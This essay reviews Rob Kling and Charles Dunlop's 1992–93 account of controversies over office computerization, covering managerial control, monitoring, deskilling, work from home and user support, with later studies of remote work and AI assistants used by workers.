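# Rob Kling and Charles Dunlop on Computerization, White-Collar Work and the Productivity Paradox

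## The debate over office computers before 1992

Computerization means introducing and continuing to use computer systems in an organization, along with the changes in work that accompany them. Through the 1980s, researchers, journalists and advocates for office workers argued about how it would affect white-collar work, the clerical, professional and managerial jobs done mostly in offices. They disagreed about whether computers would tighten managers' control and whether jobs would demand more or less skill. They also disagreed about whether spending on computers would ever raise output, a puzzle that economists came to call the productivity paradox. Another dispute concerned the quality of worklife, meaning how good a job is for the person doing it, including how interesting, independent and pressured it is and how much social contact and support it offers. In the early 1990s Rob Kling,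 a computer scientist, and Charles Dunlop, a philosopher, reviewed these disputes together. They expected no single outcome, because organizations, workplaces and technologies differ.

The Office of Technology Assessment, the research office of the US Congress, reported in *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) that about 45 million Americans worked in offices, and that computers were changing both the skills they needed and the quality of their worklife. *The Computerization of Work* gives approximate figures for the spread of computers. About 19 million US workers had some direct or indirect involvement with computers in 1980. By 1990 the number was about 69 million, though the workforce had grown only from 96 million to 103 million.

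### Kling, Dunlop and their texts

Kling (1944–2003) earned his doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford and worked at the Stanford Research Institute's Artificial Intelligence Center. He then taught for 23 years at the University of California, Irvine, where he studied how organizations used their computers. The Los Angeles Times called him "the founding father of social informatics", the field that studies computing together with its social setting. Dunlop came to the subject from philosophy. His faculty page at the University of Michigan-Flint lists a 1973 doctorate from Duke, a book on the philosophy of dreaming and a 1987 master's degree in computer science.

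In 1991 Kling and Dunlop edited *Computerization and Controversy: Value Conflicts and Social Choices*, an anthology of opposing views. It included Judith Perrolle, who warned that managers would build "intellectual assembly lines" for professionals, and John Sculley of Apple, who hoped that computers would do for education what the printing press had done for the Renaissance.

Kling and Dunlop then wrote a review article together, *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (1992), for a book on human-computer interaction. Kling posted a draft in five files to three Usenet discussion groups on 24 July 1992. The article appeared in the journal *The Information Society* as *Controversies about computerization and the character of white collar worklife* (Kling and Dunlop 1993), on the first 29 pages of volume 9. The account of their arguments below is based on the third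 and fourth files of the draft, which run from the control of work to the conclusions, and on the abstract of the printed article. The wording of the printed text may differ.

After that Kling worked alone. Only his name appears on the second edition of the anthology, published in 1996, and on the essay that leads its third section, *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (1996). Dunlop may or may not have shared the views on productivity that Kling expresses in that edition.

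### Two forecasts for the office

People who wrote about office technology used grand language well before Kling and Dunlop reviewed the field. In *Office*, a working paper from MIT's business school, Keen (1982) remarked on their "radical vocabulary", which included rallying cries such as "The Third Industrial Revolution" and "The Office of the Future".

Vincent Giuliano (1982) gave the best-known version of the hopeful forecast in *The Mechanization of Office Work*, an article for *Scientific American*. He argued that a shift from paper to electronics could improve productivity, customer service and job satisfaction. As Kling and Dunlop summarize his account, managers had organized the "industrial age" office for efficiency, and they would organize the "information-age" office in a way that also made jobs better. Giuliano was therefore predicting both that new equipment would make better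 jobs possible and that managers would choose to provide them.

Abbe Mowshowitz expected managers to run computerized offices like factories. In "The Social Dimensions of Office Automation", a 1986 essay that Kling and Dunlop quote at length, he wrote that "the lessons of the factory are the guiding principles of office automation". He argued that large offices had already turned clerical work into something like factory production, and that the new systems would consolidate the change. He expected clerks to face stricter discipline. Professionals and managers would then gradually lose autonomy too, as their tasks were broken into fragments and computers monitored their work. People would communicate more through machines and have fewer chances to deal with one another directly. His argument drew on Harry Braverman's theory that managers use technology to control workers and cut labor costs.

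The pessimists took some of their best material from the people promoting the equipment. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* quoted one business expert who welcomed electronics as "a way to enforce discipline and standardization in the office". The article also cited an estimate by the electronics firm Siemens that 40% of office work would be suitable for automation by 1990, and pointed out that women held at least 90% of the jobs most exposed, such as typist, file clerk and bank teller. Olson and Turner (1985) observed in *Rethinking Office Automation* that the debate was gaining momentum because automation had begun to reach so many office jobs.

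Giuliano and Mowshowitz both thought that managers had run large offices on industrial lines. They disagreed about what those managers would do with better machines, and each made a prediction about managers in general. Kling and Dunlop objected that Giuliano, Mowshowitz and Andrew Clement, a critic of computerized control, make powerful arguments but "treat organizations as if they are all alike". In the same passage, they charged all three with using the rhetoric of anti-utopianism. That is surely a slip in Giuliano's case, since his forecast was cheerful, but the complaint about uniformity fits all three.

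### Kling's five genres

Kling had already explained why so much writing about computers had this uniform quality. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling (1990) sorted non-fiction on the subject into five genres, and he developed the scheme further in a journal version of the same title (Kling 1994). The scheme is his alone, though he thanked Dunlop for discussions of it. He used "genre" to mean a body of work that follows shared conventions. Conventions make a text easy to follow, but they also keep certain subjects out of it, and he gave the example that writers of romantic comedies have trouble exploring boredom.

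Technological utopian writing treats a particular technology as the key to a good society; describing amazing gadgets isn't enough. Kling's examples include the British author Tom Stonier, who predicted in 1983 that the post-industrial economy would eliminate "authoritarianism, war, and strife". In anti-utopian writing, a broad family of technologies brings about a harsher society. Kling's examples include Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which Weizenbaum looked at the *New York Times*'s new electronic news archive and foresaw a time when people would no longer accept any record of the past outside such systems. Kling also counted Mowshowitz as an anti-utopian.

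The other three genres depend on observation. Social realists describe in detail how people use computers in a particular setting. Social theorists build concepts that apply across settings. Kling's example was the "web model" that he and Walt Scacchi had proposed in 1982. In this model, a computer system is a bundle of equipment, applications and techniques that one cannot understand apart from the organization's politics, supporting resources and past commitments. Writers of analytical reduction choose a few concepts, often measure them, and examine how they relate. Starr Roxanne Hiltz, for instance, gave questionnaires to users of four computer conferencing systems before and after a period of use, and combined four of the questions into a measure of productivity. On all four systems, improvement correlated most strongly with whether people had expected the system to make them more productive.

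The difference between the genres is clearest where two writers covered the same product. In 1989 Frank Derfler reviewed group calendar software for *PC Magazine*. He saw that such programs are useless unless everyone keeps a personal calendar up to date, and he proposed a technical remedy, a calendar that pops up on the screen whatever else the user is doing. Jonathan Grudin, writing the same year, asked who would do the updating. The managers who want to call meetings often have secretaries to keep their calendars, while a professional without a secretary does extra work so that somebody else can schedule her time. Kling classed Derfler's review as utopian writing and Grudin's article as social realism. Grudin's question is clearly more useful to anybody deciding whether to buy the software. Asking it takes no special theory, but the writer has to notice that people in an office have unequal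 power.

Kling had four complaints about the utopian and anti-utopian genres:

- Utopians leave out serious conflict, while anti-utopians usually describe a conflict that one side has all but won.
- Utopians assume that people have whatever skills a system demands. Anti-utopians vary, but they too rarely describe the usual situation, in which people handle some tasks well and muddle through others with help from co-workers.
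- Utopians expect further technology to solve the problems that technology causes, and anti-utopians understate what technology is good for.
- Both present the changes they foresee as practically certain once the technology spreads.

He called the last of these a fatal flaw. In the 1990 version he also gave a rough test for placing a text. If the author dwells on problems, the test is whether the analysis allows for good outcomes and describes the conditions that produce them. If the author describes a benign future, the test is how well the analysis identifies what could go wrong and why. Mowshowitz fails this test because, as Kling pointed out, Mowshowitz never considers that professionals might use their standing to resist, or that some had already used computers to make their own jobs more interesting.

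These objections are mostly to how such authors reason. Kling did not check old forecasts against what happened, so "least reliable" is not a finding about how often utopians and anti-utopians are wrong. The comparison is also a little unfair to forecasters. Kling conceded that social realists focus so much on the present that they do not examine long-term possibilities very well, and he thought the two utopian genres legitimate because they explore "the limits of the possible". He also had a stake in the comparison, since he cited his own work under each of the three genres he preferred.

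Kling did grow more careful about what those genres could deliver. In both versions he imagines the label that a social realist tacitly attaches to a book. In 1990 it ends with a promise to "tell you how it really is", and in 1994 with "I will tell what I have seen". He also narrowed his criticism of Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, which he regarded as a hybrid of field study and anti-utopian argument. He first wrote that all of her cases ended with computers degrading work, but later said this only of her white-collar cases.

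### Comparing positions without resolving them

In their joint article, Kling and Dunlop set out to identify the main controversies in a literature scattered over many books and journals. They grouped them under control, support systems and the social design of computer systems. They had to assemble much of the debate themselves, because the opponents had seldom answered one another. Some specialists in software for group work wrote as if people in a group mainly cooperate, while critics of management wrote as if the main issue were control. Kling and Dunlop observed that authors "often take positions without carefully discussing the alternative positions". Some of the argument had not reached print, including much of the disagreement between field researchers and the vendors who told customers that new technology would improve their work by itself.

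Kling and Dunlop wrote, "We have not tried to resolve the controversies here," and admitted that their own beliefs had shaped their choice of topics and illustrations.

The admission was necessary because their restraint is limited. Kling and Dunlop use the names of the genres as terms of praise and blame. On whether better video and data links would lead more people to work from home, for example, they set a "realist observation" that managers would still worry about control against "technological utopian dreams". The wording leaves little doubt which view they favor. They also dismiss the traditional mathematical approach to systems design as "intellectually bankrupt". The anthology was no more neutral. Kling referred readers to it for a detailed critique of Sculley, one of its contributors. Even the statement that they "do not expect to see a single logic" is a judgment of sorts. If it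 is right, Giuliano and Mowshowitz are both wrong as general forecasters, though either may be right about particular offices.

Still, a preference for field studies is compatible with leaving open the question of where office work was heading overall, and even gives a reason to do so. A study of one office can show that something is possible and under what conditions it happened. Kling and Dunlop said that one or two cases would not resolve the debate over whether technology transforms organizations, but could focus it. On this reading, they withheld judgment about the overall direction of office work but felt free to judge the quality of the evidence, which seems reasonable.

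They did not address the possibility that their preferred evidence favored their conclusion. Researchers who study workplaces one at a time will find differences between them. Mowshowitz had anticipated this and, Kling reports, dismissed studies of such variations as concerned with "minutiae". He dismissed them too quickly, since the variations matter a good deal to the people working in those offices, but he had a point about trends. If employers lower the level of skill mainly by hiring more routine clerks and fewer skilled staff, while the content of each job stays much the same, a researcher could spend a year in one of those offices, find the remaining staff satisfied, and miss the change. Detecting it would require figures for whole occupations over many years.

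Kling and Dunlop acknowledged that the "modest band of empirical researchers" could study only a small fraction of the technologies, occupations and industries involved. They nevertheless maintained that the key themes carried over to new technologies and other kinds of work.

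## Control, monitoring and skill in the 1992–93 article

The theory behind Mowshowitz's forecast of factory discipline in the office came from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the founding text of labor process theory. In *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, a review of the book, Coombs wrote that Marx had been the last person to say anything of substance on the subject.

Braverman started from a conflict of interest between employers and workers. A firm that wants the largest possible profit tries to keep wages down. But a wage buys only a worker's time, and the amount of work done in that time can vary. A worker who alone knows how to do a job can largely set the pace. Managers therefore study the job, move the planning and judgment into a specialist department or a machine, and leave simpler steps for everybody else. They can then hire people at lower wages, replace them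 easily and see at once when a step takes too long. As Carter explains in *Defending Marx and Braverman*, Braverman took from Marx the idea that the drive to accumulate capital constantly transforms production. He therefore expected managers to do this relentlessly, in offices as well as factories, whatever their personal inclinations.

Kling and Dunlop report several objections to Braverman. Critics complained that he treated workers as passive, although by the 1950s industrial sociologists had described how workers become skilled at defeating incentive schemes and monitoring systems. He also ignored managers who try to raise output by offering more responsibility and better pay and by improving morale. Like the forecasters who followed him, he made little allowance for differences between firms.

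The objection about resistance is weaker than the one about other ways of raising output, because it shows only that managers may fail to get the control they want. If a firm can make as much money by trusting its staff and paying them well, we can't predict how it will use computers just from knowing that it wants profit. A defender of Braverman could reply that responsibility and morale are subtler forms of control, but then the theory would fit almost any office and no longer predict that skill will fall.

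### Central systems and personal computers

Many professionals grew fond of personal computers in the 1980s. Engineers put away their slide rules and accountants took up spreadsheets. Kling and Dunlop observe that these people often adapted the machines in ways that gave them more control over their work.

In 1988, Andrew Clement expected this independence to be temporary. He examined Systems Network Architecture, IBM's scheme for connecting its machines, with which the company had tried to make PCs communicate through a mainframe. He argued that if this succeeded, firms would absorb PCs into their central systems and use them to extend managers' control. He compared the PCs to Trojan horses because staff would have welcomed them as tools of their own.

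Kling and Dunlop accepted that central systems make it easier to tighten technical standards and control over work, but questioned whether such systems require that tightening. Electronic mail, for example, needs a shared system, yet some analysts hoped it would let workers bypass rigid bureaucratic procedures. Complete independence also had a drawback, because people who each choose their own software find it harder to work together.

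Iacono and Kling (1988) had already made a similar point about word processors in *Computer Systems as Institutions*. Some organizations moved their operators into a central word processing pool when they bought the machines. The equipment did not require a pool, and other organizations spread the same machines among their departments. A technician in a pool and a secretary in a department could therefore have very different jobs while using identical equipment.

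This is a good answer to the view that technology alone determines the outcome, but Clement's forecast was largely about managers. He could agree that a network leaves them a choice and still expect them to choose control. Kling and Dunlop's evidence on those choices is mixed. They say that many organizations introduced PCs in a way that tacitly gave workers more autonomy. They also retell a case from Shoshana Zuboff's research at a large drug company, where about 130 professional women formed a private electronic conference. Male managers felt threatened, upper managers discouraged participation, and many of the women soon dropped out. Kling and Dunlop suspected that electronic communication mostly helps groups that upper managers consider safe, except in places with strong norms against censorship, such as universities and research laboratories. This view is closer to Clement's than their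 general reply suggests.

The choice can also become harder to reverse. Iacono and Kling argued that a well-used computer system becomes an institution, a set of arrangements that persists even when powerful people want to change it. Their example was the US Social Security Administration, which issued about 40 million checks a month with a system from the 1950s. The agency had tried and failed at least three times in fifteen years to overhaul it. A firm that sets up its network for close central control may have similar trouble loosening that control later.

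In *Worker Autonomy and the Drama of Digital Networks in Organizations*, Brey (1999) later agreed that office networks can raise or lower workers' autonomy, depending largely on how the organization already works. But he also described software that restricts people without any supervisor watching them. One hospital's record system accepted only individual entries, so each action taken for a patient became a single nurse's responsibility. The nurses complained that it did not support shared responsibility. The hospital could have bought a different system, but once this one was in place the nurses had little say in how to use it. Whether a system merely permits control therefore depends on whether one considers the organization's choices or the workers'.

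### Monitoring by managers and by other departments

Employers measured office work long before they had computers. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* mentions mechanical keystroke counters on typewriters before 1913, and supervisors who listened to telephone operators' calls from the 1920s. Computers made such measurement cheap, continuous and hard to notice. By 1987 the subject was prominent enough that the Office of Technology Assessment reported on it to the US Congress. Its report, *The Electronic Supervisor*, dealt with systems that measure how fast or accurately employees work.

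Kling and Dunlop report that defenders of monitoring said managers have a right to know whether their staff are working. Defenders also said that a supervisor can see a queue of customers or a stack of paper but learns little from glancing at someone's screen. Critics compared a supervisor who walks around the office and talks to people about their work and their lives, which can build loyalty, with one who stays at a distance and receives frequent counts of keystrokes, transactions or calls. They said that staff feel constantly judged by the distant supervisor, who also has fewer chances to motivate them by anything except fear.

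In "Big Brother and the Sweatshop", an essay in Kling and Dunlop's anthology, the sociologist Paul Attewell asked when managers would bother to monitor workers. He compared the predictions of five theories. Neo-Marxists expect managers to monitor wherever it will cut labor costs. Contingency theorists expect supervision to vary with the task, so that counting suits uniform transactions much better than work that changes from day to day. Product-lifecycle theorists expect a firm to worry more about labor costs once its product is mature and rivals compete on price. Theorists of corporate culture look to a firm's values and habits, while industrial sociologists look at how supervisors and workers deal with one another, including the evasions.

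Attewell concluded that managers have enormous incentives in principle to watch their subordinates, but that practical conditions discourage using computers to do so in the vast majority of workplaces. One reason is that labor is only one of the things a manager must control. Kling and Dunlop give the example of a group that handles investments worth many millions of dollars. Its manager will care far more about the quality of decisions than about saving a few thousand dollars in salaries. But where labor is the main cost and mistakes cost little, a manager has good reason to push people to work as fast as possible. Attewell's model combined a firm's environment, culture, business strategy, organization of work and labor market.

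A rough calculation fits his conclusion. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* cites a 1987 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment that employers used computer-generated statistics to evaluate six million office workers. The agency had counted about 45 million office workers two years earlier, so the share was around 13%, a minority but not a negligible one. The figure covers only the early years of office networks, so it can't show whether monitoring would stay uncommon once it cost almost nothing.

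Attewell, like Braverman, was mainly concerned with managers watching subordinates. Kling and Suzanne Iacono had found a different pattern in their 1984 study of complex inventory control systems in manufacturing firms. They compared three explanations of how such systems affect control. In the first, managers use information to direct their subordinates. In the second, departments of similar standing negotiate. In the third, their own "institutional" model, information can flow up, down and sideways, and people in one unit can enforce the organization's norms on people in another. For instance, if a stockroom is late in recording a delivery, production planners may see the gap on their screens and demand better records, even though they don't supervise the stockroom staff.

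Kling co-wrote the study comparing the three models, which he and Dunlop generously call rigorous. Still, the idea applies beyond factories to any system in which colleagues can see one another's work. In *Cooperation and Control in Computer Supported Work*, Kling (1991) gave the example of software that stores the discussions behind a design. Colleagues can use it to understand why a team made its decisions, but if the product fails, they can also see who rejected the option that now looks obviously better. Designers can therefore feel watched even if no manager planned any surveillance. Those who fear this exposure may avoid the software, and Kling asked whether that would be irrational.

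### Why few people worked from home

Kling and Dunlop's best case for the importance of control concerned working at home with computers, which firms mostly declined to adopt. The futurist Alvin Toffler had imagined homes with computers and communications equipment as "electronic cottages", but by 1992 no large firm had sent a large fraction of its full-time staff to work this way.

Kling and Dunlop attributed much of this to managers' wish to maintain control. A manager can easily see that people are in the office from nine to five, but supervising them at home means agreeing in detail on what they will produce each week or month. They noted that some high-technology firms promoted the benefits of computing to everyone else while refusing to let many of their own professionals work at home part of the time.

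The anthropologist Constance Perin had made a similar argument about managers. Kling found it persuasive but a bit too simple, because universities and research laboratories let some of their highest-status professionals work at home. The exception probably supports the argument, since managers seldom supervise these professionals closely.

Kling and Dunlop, who both did much of their reading and writing at home, acknowledged that control was not the only obstacle to working there. People at home can miss meetings and promotions, and neighbors drop in. In a 1989 study of computer professionals who worked at home full time, Margrethe Olson found lower job satisfaction, weaker commitment to the organization and more conflict between roles. Kling and Dunlop left open whether working at home one to three days a week would become more common.

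Work from home spread after the pandemic forced employers to try it. In *The Evolution of Work from Home*, José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (2023) estimated that Americans worked 28% of their paid days at home in mid-2023, about four times the share in 2019. Most office workers had owned adequate equipment for years before 2020, so the long delay supports Kling and Dunlop. So does an experiment at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, which randomly allowed some of 1,612 employees to work at home two days a week. Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang (2024) reported in *Hybrid Working from Home Improves Retention without Damaging Performance* that resignations fell by a third and that performance reviews over two years showed no harm. Managers had expected productivity to fall by 2.6% on average, but afterward they estimated a 1% gain.

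That suggests managers' doubts had been a real barrier and were partly mistaken. It doesn't isolate the effect of control, because video meetings had also improved and the pandemic made everyone learn to use them at once. Control also didn't disappear when people went home. Brey had warned in 1999 that working at home increases autonomy only if the employer does not monitor it extensively.

### Skill in the job and skill in the worker

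The argument over skill had the same structure as the argument over control. Judith Perrolle's "Intellectual Assembly Lines" applied Braverman's theory to professionals. Her example was the application generator, a tool that simplifies programming. Some of these tools let a clerk earning $20,000 a year write programs that a firm would otherwise give to a university-trained programmer earning $40,000. Perrolle expected managers to use expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, in the same way. Professional jobs would then require less skill and lose pay, autonomy and status. She also predicted that as intellectual skill lost prestige, people would come to define being human by feeling instead of intellect.

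Halving the salary does not necessarily halve the cost of a program, since the clerk may work more slowly or need a programmer's help when something goes wrong. But the savings could still be large enough to tempt a firm, which is sufficient for Perrolle's argument.

Kling and Dunlop replied that she had overlooked the most successful business software of the 1980s. A manager could use spreadsheets to regiment work, but most applications seemed to create new possibilities for professionals and sometimes for their clerical assistants. They thought professionals and managers might also become the main users of application generators, because they wanted new systems faster than their programmers could supply them.

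The spreadsheet is a good counterexample to the claim that business software always reduces skill. It is less useful as a guide to expert systems, because professionals often chose spreadsheets for themselves, whereas Perrolle was writing about systems that managers would choose for them. Kling and Dunlop also had no count of how firms used spreadsheets, which they acknowledged by writing "seemed". They conceded a good deal to Perrolle on power, accepting that workers had often had no systematic voice in large computer projects, that few white-collar workers belonged to unions, and that professionals were particularly hostile to unions.

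The field study that most resembles Perrolle's assembly line is Wanda Orlikowski's *Integrated information environment or matrix of control?* (1991). Kling and Dunlop describe her study of a large international computer-consulting firm that hired graduates with no significant computing experience, trained them in its own methods, and every two years either promoted them or made them leave. The firm had introduced tools for designing software. These tools enforced a sequence of steps, so a consultant had to define every data table fully before using it in a program.

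The firm now spent less effort on training recruits than it had before, and it could bill their work at higher multiples. Some intermediate-level consultants found ways around the restrictions when they were short of time, though their managers disapproved. The youngest consultants did not realize that their jobs required less skill than the same jobs had before the tools arrived. They liked the menus and being able to make a change without rewriting a whole document.

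One firm is too few to establish how common this was, but the case suggests that asking people whether they enjoy their work may be an unreliable way to measure deskilling. These consultants had never done the earlier version of the job, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Kling and Dunlop used the example of a law office to distinguish the skill a task requires from the skill a worker uses, which the debate tended to confuse. If a firm reorganizes its routine documents so that secretaries can produce them instead of lawyers, the work requires less skill than it did when lawyers handled it, but the secretaries use more skill than before. Doing these tasks full-time might bore a lawyer but fascinate someone who used to type letters and wants to become a paralegal.

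In Perrolle's programming example, the clerk who learns to use an application generator has moved up, perhaps with a raise. The programmer has lost a job or moved to harder work, and the firm pays less for its programs. A survey of the clerks would correctly find upgrading, while a study of the programming job would correctly find deskilling. To learn what happened to skill overall, researchers would also have to follow the programmers.

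### Later evidence on skill

Labor economists later made some progress by looking at tasks instead of whole jobs. Conventional software can do a task only if a programmer can write down every step in advance. That is possible fairly well for bookkeeping but not for driving a truck through traffic, although people with similar schooling did both in the 1970s. On this account, computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more valuable in non-routine tasks that use the results, such as diagnosing an unexpected problem. US job ratings from 1960 to 1998 fit this account, because industries that computerized more shifted more of their work from routine tasks to non-routine analysis and communication.

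This history counts against Braverman's expectation of general deskilling. It also poses a slight difficulty for Kling and Dunlop, who did not expect a single logic, because it shows a consistent tendency across many industries. The two findings are compatible, since a firm like Orlikowski's consulting firm can differ from its industry's average.

Language models have since weakened the distinction between routine and non-routine work, because they can draft a letter or answer a complaint without anyone having written down the steps. Customer service is a good example. Kling and Dunlop had cited a 1989 case study by Robert Kraut, Susan Dumais and Susan Koch in which computerization mainly simplified the work of customer service representatives. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually gave them an AI assistant that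 suggested replies during text chats (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025).

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

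The gradual introduction makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the field studies of the 1980s. Its implications for skill depend on the distinction in the law-office example. New agents became better at the work, and some of the improvement lasted through outages of the assistant, suggesting that they had learned something. But experience also became less necessary for doing the job well, which is the condition under which Perrolle expected employers to pay less for it. The study doesn't track long-run wages, and because it covers one company, it can't show how much the result depends on the organization.

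Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterward, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster. Engineers who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, the kind of variation Kling and Dunlop would have expected. But that comparison is weaker than the main one because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

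## Support, work redesign and the quality of worklife

Kling and Dunlop thought the same computer system could improve one person's job and make another's worse. They thought much depended on whether people could get training and help, what their employer rewarded, who had authority over the work, and whether users had a say in the system's design. Many of the researchers they drew on argued that firms would gain little economically from a new system unless they changed people's responsibilities, working relationships and rewards at the same time.

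### Training, help and things that go wrong

Kling and Dunlop used the term "computing infrastructure" for the resources, besides the computer system itself, that people need to make the system usable. These include office space, electricity and communication lines, people who can operate and repair the equipment, and established ways of sharing resources. A shortage of any of these can make good equipment nearly useless. Some poorly funded public schools, for example, struggled to use advanced computers they had received as gifts.

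Managers often underestimated how much support people would need. In a case Andrew Clement reported in 1990, managers described the secretaries' new systems as "super typewriters" that required no special training, and they were badly wrong. Training also looked expensive next to the software. In Kling and Dunlop's example, a professional spends $500 worth of working time learning a $150 package.

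Training can still be a good investment. If the professional's time costs $25 an hour, saving half an hour a week would recover the $650 in a year. An employer that refuses to pay for a course still pays for the hours people spend working things out for themselves, though those hours never appear in a training budget.

Kling and Dunlop report that one of them remembered a research administrator at a large food company who wanted to print his budget categories in bigger, bolder type. He knew his spreadsheet could do it because he had seen such a report in an advertisement. He needed to learn the program's macro facility, but he couldn't find that out from the manual, and the company's PC consultants were too busy installing machines to help anyone use them. Though the problem was minor, the company's staffing decision left him feeling that his ignorance was a personal failing.

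Better training would not have removed every difficulty. In a 1986 study of routine computer use, Les Gasser described anomalies, which are differences between how people expect a system to behave and how it does. Kling and Dunlop illustrated the idea with a tax bill. In 1990 Princeton, Massachusetts, paid the state ten cents it had underpaid in tax, and the state then billed the town for one cent in interest. Kling later added that each transaction cost 29 cents in postage and several dollars in staff time and computing. The program was probably working as its designers intended, by calculating interest on every underpayment.

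Gasser argued that better equipment could reduce anomalies but never eliminate them. People who use a system depend on other groups for data, training and repairs, and those groups have their own work to do. Somebody has to notice when a result is wrong and find a way around it. A computer can therefore make a job more complex even when its buyers wanted to simplify the work. Whether the extra complexity is interesting or tiresome probably depends on whether the worker has the time and authority to fix the problem.

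### The survey of 38 work groups

Kling and Dunlop took their statistical evidence that support matters from a survey Kling had helped run. Lepore, Kling and colleagues (1989), in *Implementing Desktop Computing, Infrastructure, and Quality of Worklife*, studied 38 white-collar work groups in ten organizations, all with at least one terminal or workstation for every two people. They received 357 usable questionnaires, a response rate of 86%, and conducted about 50 interviews. They averaged the questionnaire answers within each group and compared the groups.

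They called a group "grass-roots" if its own members made the main decisions about computers, and "top-down" if upper managers or outside technical specialists made them. One insurance company had both kinds. In its pensions division, an actuary persuaded a vice president to let the division buy a minicomputer because the central data-processing department had a long backlog. In its word processing center, another vice president replaced the operators' machines with IBM equipment for compatibility. The operators objected that the new menus were cumbersome.

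The researchers also asked people whether they had adequate training and support, and divided the groups again by their answers. The averages below are on a scale from −3 to +3. For enrichment and effort, zero means people thought desktop computers had changed nothing. For the other measures, zero is a neutral answer.

| Measure | Grass-roots, adequate support (16 groups) | Top-down, adequate support (10 groups) | Grass-roots, inadequate support (4 groups) | Top-down, inadequate support (8 groups) |
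|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in job enrichment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in work effort | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Computing expertise and involvement | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Complexity of work | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Say in decisions about work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Groups that had both adequate support and control over their computers did best on every measure, if complex work counts as a benefit. The differences are small in absolute terms. A score of 1 would mean computers had "slightly increased" enrichment, and even the best-placed groups averaged only half that. But most groups gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on this measure, so a gap of 0.4 between the best-placed and worst-placed groups is large by comparison.

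Kling and Dunlop wrote that people in the study reported better worklives where training and consulting were best developed. This slightly simplifies the result, because the main statistical test compared the 16 groups that had both advantages with all the others, so it did not isolate the effect of support. The averages for most measures are still consistent with their summary. Among top-down groups, for instance, those with adequate support reported more enrichment and much more expertise, but their work was no more complex.

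The survey can't show that support or control caused the better worklives. Professionals made up 80% of the grass-roots groups, while clerks made up 67% of the top-down groups, and professionals usually have more complex work and more say in it whether or not they choose their computers. The same people also rated both their support and their jobs, so a generally content person might have rated both favorably.

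Lepore and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the social organization of computing shaped people's experience of work "much more" than the equipment did. Their data don't support a claim that strong, because the grass-roots groups were also more likely to have stand-alone microcomputers. The National Science Foundation (1987) had funded a plan to survey users three times over three years, which could have shown whether better support came before better worklives. Lepore and colleagues used only the first round in their 1989 paper, and acknowledged that they still had to test the direction of causation.

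A thesis by Lee gives some separate support for the link with training. Staff at sites with formal training on computerized equipment were more satisfied with their jobs than staff at sites without it, and felt they became productive sooner. Managers' job satisfaction was about the same at both kinds of site. If that is typical, the people who decide whether to pay for training may notice its benefits less than their staff do.

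### Groupware and the reward for sharing

Training alone may not be enough, as experience with groupware, software for people who work together, shows. Bullen and Bennett (1990), in *Groupware in practice*, examined how work groups used some of the best commercial products of the time. Kling and Dunlop report that people valued electronic mail most, and that many found the other features hard to use routinely or not worth the trouble. Many groups slowly learned that they would have to reorganize their work to get the full benefit. Grudin traced many failures of such software to a problem also found with shared calendars, which is that the people who do the extra work are often not the ones who benefit.

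In Bullen and Bennett's study, members and managers of the best-performing groups had worked to set clear goals and reward commitment. These groups were not always the most computerized. A well-run group may perform well with almost any software, so the comparison is better evidence for good management than for any particular way of introducing computers.

Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, examined the effect of rewards more closely. She studied a large consulting firm that had bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and databases, for all its consultants and support staff. The firm's chief information officer expected it to revolutionize how they exchanged expertise. Between February and June 1991, Orlikowski conducted 91 interviews with people in one office, at headquarters and in the technology group, starting before the office installed the program.

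The consultants made little use of Notes, partly because many did not understand what it was for. One asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. Classroom training lasted at most four hours and covered basic functions, with little about how a group might use them. The firm's rewards also discouraged use, because the firm judged consultants largely by the hours they could bill to clients, and they did not see how to bill time spent on Notes. Those below the top rank also competed for a small number of promotions under an "up or out" system. One who was trying to develop a distinctive specialty said that if he shared it, "you'd get the credit not me".

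A consultant in this position who contributes to the database gives colleagues the specialized knowledge that might have earned a promotion, and loses billable hours writing it up. The firm might gain, but it did not pay consultants to contribute. More training would have helped people understand Notes, but would not have changed these incentives.

The firm's technology staff did use Notes to exchange technical expertise. They did not have to fill their days with billable hours or compete for promotion as the consultants did. Orlikowski took the contrast as support for her explanation, and it is good evidence because both groups had the same software. It isn't conclusive, since the technologists also understood the program better and had technical problems that were easy to discuss in writing. She also warned that her findings covered only the first months of use. In *Evolving with Notes*,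 she later described a customer support department that introduced the same product successfully and, over two years, changed how it distributed work and shared knowledge, so the consultants' reluctance was not an inevitable response to the software.

### Informating and the paper mill

Some writers expected computers to give workers more authority. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) distinguished automating work from "informating" it. Automating a task means having a machine do what a person did, usually to cut costs or make the result more reliable. But a computer that controls a process can also record and display what is happening, which lets people see and analyze parts of the work that were previously hidden. Zuboff called this "informating" and thought it would demand more abstract and analytical skills.

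The example Kling and Dunlop found most convincing was a system for tracking expenses in a paper mill. Operators had never been able to see the cost of chemicals and other ingredients while they were making a batch. Once the new system showed them these costs, many experimented with the controls and found settings that reduced costs significantly. The information was useful because the operators could act on it at once and see whether the cost fell.

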